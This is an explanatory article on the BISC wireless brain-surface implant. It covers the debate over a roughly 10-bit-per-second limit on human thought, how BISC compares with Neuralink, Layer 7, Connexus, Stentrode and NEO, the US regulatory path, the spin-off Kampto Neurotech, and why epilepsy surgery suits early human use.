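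If slow fingers were the problem, people should be able to take in information much faster than they can type it. Zheng and Meister tested this with competition records. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's Cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so one record-holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. He had to remember the cube as well as see it, so memory might have been the bottleneck. But a champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards managed about 18 bits per second, even though he had to retain the order for five minutes. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says these rates are so closely matched that neither the fingers nor the voice can be a tight bottleneck.

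Zheng and Meister suspect that the limit exists because people think about one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and Meister told Scientific American that a telephone would be just as fast.

The figure of about 10 bits per second is approximate. The rates behind it range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, partly because researchers counted information differently. An implant that let people write several times faster than they type might therefore fit within the limit, and many people would find it useful. Musk's forecasts of 1,000 bits per second or more far exceed it.

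The argument also hardly applies to patients who have lost their speech. At 1.5 or 5 bits per second, the interface is slower than their speech was before their illness, so better electrodes and decoders could help them a great deal. Zheng and Meister accept that such devices could benefit people with ALS, but point out that most paralysed people can still talk and could give a robot short spoken commands without an operation.

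### Replies to the 10-bit limit

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit applies only to deliberate thought. Their reply, as summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), is that unconscious control of movement carries far more information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including signals for standing, walking and recovering from a stumble would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the case for the limit on conscious tasks "pretty airtight". The objection is therefore a much better reason to want a faster link to a prosthetic limb than to a chatbot.

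Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, replies that a slow message can still require detailed recording. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares the problem to a speed camera. A licence plate has only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels could not read them. This is the best argument for devices like BISC. Even if a person produces only 10 bits per second, those bits may be spread across thousands of noisy signals, so recording more channels could make the decoder more accurate.

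Angle also calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. This is weaker evidence against the limit, because it treats every joint as independent and every moment as unpredictable. Real joints move together, and a posture usually resembles the one a tenth of a second earlier, so the calculation overstates the information in actual movement.

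He also argues that people care about more than finishing a task. Someone who has a robot play golf for them misses the experience of playing, and hearing a face described doesn't replace seeing it. A high-bandwidth implant might be worth having for the experience it restores, even if it didn't help its user make decisions faster.

Jiang takes a middle position, arguing that existing estimates can't rule out a faster stream of thoughts inside the brain because they all come from people using their natural bodies. But a decoder that picked up such a stream would also pick up words the person had considered and rejected. The user would have to confirm what they meant to say, which could become the new bottleneck. A language model that predicts the user's words could reduce the number of confirmations, but it might output words the user didn't mean.

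Implants are beginning to decode more than one kind of action at once. Stoddard (2026), in *Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars*, reports on a device that may let paralysed people talk and gesture simultaneously. This doesn't contradict Zheng and Meister, because people's gestures often express the same thought as their words. A device that let someone convey two unrelated messages at once, both at full speed, would seriously challenge their view.

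Cursor games could provide another test, since implant companies already use them. To score 100 bits per second on a grid of 1,000 squares, a player would have to find and click ten new targets every second. The eyes might not be able to find targets that fast, so failure wouldn't prove that thought itself is slow. A fairer test would compare how fast people compose their own messages through an implant with how fast people speak aloud.

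## How BISC compares with other implants and how near it is to patients

BISC's clearest advantage over other implants is its size. Jung and colleagues express this as volumetric efficiency, the number of channels an implant can record at once divided by its volume. BISC records up to 1,024 channels and occupies 7.2 mm³, or about 142 channels per cubic millimetre. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* reports that this is more than 400 times the figure for the closest competitor.

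The closest competitor is Neuralink's implant, which also records 1,024 channels. Its case takes up about 3,300 mm³, so it has 0.31 channels per cubic millimetre. BISC's figure is about 460 times as high, entirely because BISC is smaller.

BISC keeps a large lead in channels per cubic millimetre even when fewer of its channels are counted. Its figure falls to 36 in the 256-channel mode, which the team used for touch, arm movement, gratings and photographs. Counting only the 158 channels that never saturated in the pig gives 22, about 70 times Neuralink's nominal figure.

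### What channels per cubic millimetre leaves out

Jung and colleagues count only what is inside the body because, they argue, an implant's volume determines how invasive it is. They acknowledge that some competing implants perform functions that BISC leaves to its relay station. Neuralink's implant, for instance, contains a rechargeable battery and a Bluetooth radio, so its users can go for hours without wearing anything on their heads. A BISC user would have to wear the headstage whenever the implant was in use.

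The headstage has a volume of about 253,000 mm³, roughly a quarter of a litre. Including it would reduce BISC's figure to 0.004 channels per cubic millimetre, less than a seventieth of Neuralink's. That comparison would be unfair to BISC because the headstage doesn't require surgery, but it shows how much of the reduction in implant volume comes from moving parts out of the body.

Volume is also a crude guide to harm. The case of Neuralink's implant fills a hole in the skull, so it mostly displaces bone, while the threads that penetrate the brain add almost nothing to the volume. Synchron's Stentrode would have a high volume per channel because it has few channels and a transmitter in the chest, but a doctor can deliver it through a vein without opening the skull.

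Volumetric efficiency can rise without any benefit to the user. If the team thinned the silicon from 25 to 15 µm, BISC's volume would fall to about 5.8 mm³ and its efficiency would rise to 178, but the same channels would record the same signals. The measure also doesn't account for how much cortex the channels cover, whether they pick up spikes or how many years they last.

The published comparison supports an advantage for BISC over competing devices of nearly three orders of magnitude in volumetric efficiency and about two in data rate. BISC records as many channels at once as Neuralink. In Columbia's December 2025 release, Zeng made a broader claim, that BISC's capabilities "exceed those of competing devices by many orders of magnitude".

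BISC is also further from use in patients than most of the devices in that comparison. Jung and colleagues list three of the five other devices as approved for clinical trials and a fourth, NeuroPace's epilepsy implant, as approved for clinical use. They list neither approval for BISC or for the fifth device, WAND, a research device for monkeys.

### Six implants in December 2026

The table compares BISC with five implants that are in human trials or on the market. Electrode counts are per device, and some patients receive more than one device.

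| Implant | Electrodes | Position | Connection | Recipients | Regulatory status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISC | 65,536 (1,024 record at once) | Brain surface, under the dura | Wireless, through a headstage over the chip | Number not public; during surgery only | Research device |
| Neuralink | 1,024 | Threads in the cortex, case in the skull | Wireless | More than 30 | FDA permission for a pivotal trial, November 2026 |
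| Precision Layer 7 | 1,024 | Brain surface, under the dura | Wired | 37 by April 2025, all temporary | FDA clearance for up to 30 days' use, April 2025 |
| Paradromics Connexus | 421 | In the cortex, transmitter in the chest | Wireless | First long-term implant reported June 2026 | Early feasibility study |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | In a vein beside the motor cortex, transmitter in the chest | Wireless | 10 by 2025 | Early feasibility study complete |
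| Neuracle NEO | 8 | On the outside of the dura | Wireless | More than 30 in trials | Approval in China, March 2026 |

The recipient counts for Layer 7 and the Stentrode are more than a year old and probably too low by now. Counts for the different implants also aren't directly comparable, because a Layer 7 array stays on the brain for part of an operation, or for a month at most, while a Neuralink or Stentrode user may live with the implant for years.

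The evidence doesn't show which of these implants is safest. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews studies of implants inside the cortex, on its surface and in the brain's veins, and finds them difficult to compare. The patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and researchers have little data from devices that surgeons later removed. Tu also warns that no single test can establish long-term safety. BISC has the least evidence, since its only published examination of brain tissue comes from one pig.

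### Decoding speech and movement during surgery

Of these devices, Layer 7 is the most like BISC. Both are flexible µECoG arrays that record up to 1,024 channels from the brain's surface. Layer 7 spreads its electrodes over about 1.5 cm², three times the area of BISC's array, and sends the signals through wires to electronics outside the body.

In Precision's first tests in people, its arrays located the boundary between M1 and S1 within seconds in five surgical patients. In a later study, *Initial experience with the precision neuroscience Layer 7 micro-electrocorticography interface*, Lehner, Luo and colleagues (2026) decoded what patients were doing during surgery. They recruited four people aged 23 to 43 who were having brain tumours removed. The patients were awake for part of the operation, as is common when a tumour lies near areas that control movement or speech.

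Three patients used a joystick to move from the centre of a screen towards targets. The researchers trained a neural network on the recordings during the operation, and it identified which of four directions the patient had chosen with 78% to 84% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The fourth patient repeated words after hearing them, and another network identified which of four words the patient had said with 77.5% accuracy.

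The team also ran a model that turned brain signals into synthetic sound in real time. In about 20 minutes of recording, it learned to distinguish speech from silence, though it was far from producing intelligible speech. No published BISC decoder has worked in real time.

On each array, 954 to 990 of the 1,024 channels (93% to 97%) were good enough to analyse. BISC reached similar percentages on the bench, but only 62% and 70% in the two animals for which the team reported saturation. The criteria for a usable channel differed, so the gap might be smaller than it looks. Still, an array that works as soon as it touches the brain has an advantage in surgery, where the team has only a few minutes to record.

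None of the four patients had a complication that the researchers attributed to the device. Four patients are too few to say much about safety, because even if the true complication rate were 50%, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance of seeing none. Six of the 15 authors work for Precision.

Surgeons can place Precision's array briefly to map the brain, then remove it. Cavuoto reports that the company is working with Medtronic, a large medical device maker, to combine Layer 7 with Medtronic's surgical navigation system. This temporary use lets Precision sell arrays and collect human recordings while it develops a long-term implant. BISC could follow a similar path, though its radio and power link matter less in an operating theatre, where a cable is only a minor inconvenience.

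### Implants for long-term use

Seven people received Neuralink's implant at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Cavuoto put the number of Neuralink users at 21 in January 2026, and the company counted more than 30 participants by late November.

The company also announced that the FDA had approved a trial called LINK. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS may be eligible, but that Neuralink has not said how many will take part or how long the study will last. LINK is a pivotal trial, in which a company tries to show that its device is safe and effective enough to sell. The FDA has approved only the trial, so Neuralink still can't market the implant.

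Paradromics is at an earlier stage. Its Connexus implant has hundreds of fine electrodes that penetrate the cortex and can pick up spikes. According to the newsletter Cortex Signals, the company announced in November 2025 that it had FDA permission to test whether Connexus could safely restore speech and let people with severe paralysis control a computer. Paradromics and University of Michigan Health reported the first long-term implant in June 2026.

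NEO was the first of the long-term implants in the table to reach the market. China approved it in March 2026 for people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. It detects when a user tries to grasp something and closes a powered glove worn on the hand. Naveen (2026), in *Neurotech Notables #58*, lists the first commercial NEO implant among early July's news. The same month, BioWorld's *Neuracle eyes Shanghai IPO as global BCI funding surges* (2026) reported that NEO's maker was seeking a stock-market listing.

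NEO has only eight electrodes, which don't touch the brain. That is enough because the glove needs little more than a signal to open or close. An implant's commercial success may therefore depend less on its number of channels than on whether it does one useful thing reliably. A speech implant needs much more detail, so NEO's approval doesn't show that high channel counts are unnecessary.

Neuralink calls LINK the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI, and headlines called Neuracle's July operation in China the world's first commercial BCI implant. Both claims depend on excluding devices such as NeuroPace's implant, which detects abnormal brain activity and responds with electrical pulses. Jung and colleagues count it as a BCI, and NeuroPace completed a pivotal trial years ago and has sold the implant in the United States since 2013.

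CorTec's Brain Interchange, another device in their comparison, both records and stimulates. IVAM's *Second Human Implantation of CorTec’s Brain-Computer Interface Completed* (2026) reports that a second stroke patient received it in Seattle in early February. The system analyses signals from the cortex as they arrive and delivers pulses intended to help the patient recover. It has far fewer channels than BISC, but it already combines recording and stimulation in people, which BISC has yet to do in any published animal experiment.

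### BISC's first recordings in people

Columbia Engineering announced in December 2025 that studies in patients were under way. The studies consist of short recordings made during operations. Youngerman said the initial studies were providing "invaluable data" about how the device performed in a real surgical setting. The announcement did not include the number of patients or any results.

No human data from BISC appear to have become public between then and early December 2026, so nobody outside the project can yet judge how well the chip works on a human brain. The study may still be under way, since researchers often wait until they have recorded from enough patients before they publish, and a study can be on a trial register without attracting news coverage.

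Even a few minutes of recording could be enough for the team to learn how many channels saturate, whether the chip lies flat on a human brain and whether it picks up spikes. Surgeons could also learn how easily the chip breaks when they handle it under time pressure. Operating theatre equipment produces strong electrical interference, which would be a good test of BISC's short connections between electrodes and amplifiers.

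A successful recording during surgery would provide little evidence about wireless performance or lifetime in daily use, which have to be tested with the skull closed. While the brain is exposed, the wireless signals don't have to pass through bone and skin, and the chip is removed before its coatings or the brain's immune response can cause trouble.

Rival companies are also starting or planning human tests. According to the Wyss Center, a Swiss neurotechnology institute, ABILITY Neurotech has made its first human recordings for a fully implantable device that sends raw signals much faster than Bluetooth. Science Corporation, founded by a former president of Neuralink, has a pea-sized surface sensor with 520 electrodes, which it plans to place on patients' brains during operations they already need. The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026) reports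 that trials could begin in 2027. BISC started earlier than Science Corporation's sensor, but it may soon no longer be the only high-bandwidth surface implant.

Youngerman, Shepard and the Columbia neurologist Catherine Schevon won a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to use BISC in managing drug-resistant epilepsy. Columbia Engineering called the grant recent in December 2025 but did not give its size, its length or how many patients it would involve. It is probably separate from the NIH grant that the journal article acknowledges, because that grant's number has the code for the institute that covers deafness and communication disorders.

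### Kampto Neurotech

Kampto Neurotech, a company in Troy, New York, that Zeng founded, is responsible for turning BISC into a product. Columbia has a US patent on the technology, issued on 4 April 2023, and has licensed it exclusively to Kampto. Any other company that wanted to sell BISC in the United States would presumably need Kampto's agreement.

Columbia Engineering says the Columbia and Stanford teams launched Kampto, but only Zeng declares a competing interest in the journal article. Both can be true if the other researchers helped to set up the company without taking a stake in it. Universities also commonly share licence income with inventors, so any other authors named on the patent could benefit if BISC sells well. Such interests are common in university spin-offs, but Zeng helped to design, test and write about the device, so measurements by a laboratory with no connection to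 Kampto would be valuable.

Kampto's first products may make such measurements possible. The company is developing commercial versions of the chip for preclinical research, which is done in animals or in the laboratory. It can sell them without showing the FDA that they are safe in people. If several laboratories bought them, they could test BISC in many more animals than the original team has, and the chips that failed would show which parts wear out first.

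In December 2025, Kampto was also raising funds to develop a version for people. No completed investment appears to have become public since. Among its competitors, Merge Labs announced a $252 million investment in January 2026, and BrainCo, a Chinese company, reportedly received $280 million the same month. Science Corporation has raised about $490 million in total. By comparison, Columbia's original DARPA contract for BISC was worth $15.8 million.

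A low budget won't necessarily stop BISC from reaching patients, because a foundry already makes the chips and the surgery needs no custom robot. But clinical trials are expensive even if the implant is cheap, and a company also has to look after its patients for years. Tu's proposed safety framework covers the end of a device's use, partly because people can come to depend on an implant and then lose the abilities it gave them. If a small company failed, its users might still have working chips on their brains but no one to repair the headstages.

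### What US regulators require

Before a company can test a long-term brain implant in people in the United States, it has to use laboratory and animal tests to persuade the FDA that the risks are acceptable. Engineers check that the materials aren't toxic, that sterilisation works, that the seals last, that the device doesn't overheat tissue and that other electronics can't disrupt it. The main animal safety studies normally follow strict rules on record-keeping and inspection that don't apply to ordinary academic experiments.

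The company then applies for an investigational device exemption, which allows it to use an unapproved device in a study. The FDA has 30 days to respond, and a hospital ethics board must also approve the study. Short recordings during surgery sometimes need only the ethics board's approval, if the board judges that the device adds no serious risk. Columbia Engineering didn't say in its announcement which route the BISC study took.

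The first long-term study is usually an early feasibility study in a few people, during which the company can still change the design. Contrary Research, which analyses technology companies for investors, describes Neuralink's study as a way to refine the implant, the surgical robot and the decoding software before a pivotal trial. A pivotal trial tests a more or less final design, and the company submits the results when it applies to sell the device. In June 2026, Alexander reported that the most advanced BCI companies were moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials.

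Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and announced permission for its pivotal trial two years and ten months later. If Kampto implanted its first long-term patient at the end of 2027 and then moved at the same speed, it would have permission for its own pivotal trial in late 2030. Both assumptions are guesses, and probably optimistic for a company that has not yet announced any funding.

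Some devices can take a quicker route. The FDA cleared Layer 7 for temporary use because it judged the device similar enough to electrodes already on the market. BISC might also qualify for temporary use, but it would be harder to argue that a powered chip with a radio is equivalent to a passive strip of electrodes.

Kampto also has to decide whether to finalize the design before starting safety tests. The BISC team wants to change much of the present design, and has proposed a smaller headstage, slower sampling on more channels and extensions that reach other parts of the brain. Safety tests apply to a particular design, so each change could mean repeating some of them. If Kampto froze the design now, it could start testing sooner but would have to test an awkward prototype in people.

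### Obstacles particular to BISC

The headstage is the most obvious problem. It is heavy and tethered by a cable, and it would need a cap or band to hold the coil in place while the patient moved, slept and scratched.

Jung and colleagues propose to move the electronics away from the antenna and then replace most of the components with a custom chip. Both steps look feasible, since the present headstage uses ordinary commercial parts and nobody has yet tried to shrink it. But designing a custom chip can easily take a year or more.

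Power could be harder to reduce. The cable can supply the headstage with up to 1.2 amps at 12 volts, or about 14 watts. The headstage may use much less, but at 14 watts a phone-sized battery would last only about an hour. The implant itself needs just 0.064 watts, so there should be plenty of room to cut the power used by the electronics around it.

BISC's uncertain lifetime matters much less for an implant that a surgeon removes after two weeks than for one that should let a paralysed person speak for ten years. Two months of evidence from one chip is far too little for the longer use.

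Tu treats stimulation as an exposure that adds to the risks of the implant itself. The BISC team would have to establish safe limits for months of stimulation, then show that it does something useful.

Kampto could avoid most of this by starting with a product that only records. But the stimulation circuits would still be on the chip, and the published radio protocol has no check on who sends a command. The company would need to disable those circuits permanently, or convince the FDA that neither a fault nor an attacker could turn them on.

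### Why epilepsy is a sensible first use

The journal article closes with a list of diseases that BISC might help to treat, including depression, stroke and blindness. The list omits epilepsy, even though the team won its clinical grant for that disease and the current device is better suited to it than to most of the others.

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a third of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can treat some of these patients by removing the part of the brain where their seizures begin, but they have to find it first. If scans and scalp recordings don't locate it clearly, doctors may place electrodes in or on the brain and keep the patient in hospital, often for a week or two, until seizures occur.

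These patients already need electrodes inside their skulls. If the surgeon is opening the skull anyway, implanting a BISC chip would add much less risk than a separate operation for research. Doctors could place standard electrodes beside the chip and compare the two recordings of the same seizure. Two weeks is also within the time BISC has worked in animals.

Epileptic signals also suit BISC. Seizures and the brief discharges between them produce large field potentials, so the chip's failure to record large numbers of neuronal spikes would matter less. Jung and colleagues cite earlier work in which finer surface arrays mapped epileptic waveforms more precisely. If abnormal activity begins in a patch too small for a standard grid to resolve, a dense array might show where it starts and how it spreads.

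The patients could also provide safety evidence that would be almost impossible to get from healthy people. If the chip had rested on tissue that the surgeon later removed as part of the treatment, a pathologist could examine that tissue under a microscope to see how human cortex reacts to the implant.

BISC couldn't replace the standard electrodes, however, because its array covers only about half a square centimetre and the doctors don't yet know where the seizures start. A chip a few centimetres from the source might record nothing until the seizure had spread. BISC would be most useful alongside the standard electrodes, once other tests had narrowed down the location.

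Seizures often start in the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, but BISC would be awkward to use there. A thick chewing muscle covers much of the lobe and would keep the headstage farther from the chip. The BISC team cut muscle away in a monkey, but surgeons would be reluctant to do that to a patient for two weeks of recording.

A convulsion could also knock the headstage out of position, and the chip would stop recording just when doctors most wanted the data. Storage would be easier to manage, since a week of continuous recording at 39 gigabytes an hour would take up about 6.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

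Treating seizures with a permanent BISC implant would be much harder. NeuroPace's device has its battery in the skull, so it can detect and respond to abnormal activity at any time. BISC would stop working whenever the patient took off the headstage to shower or sleep.
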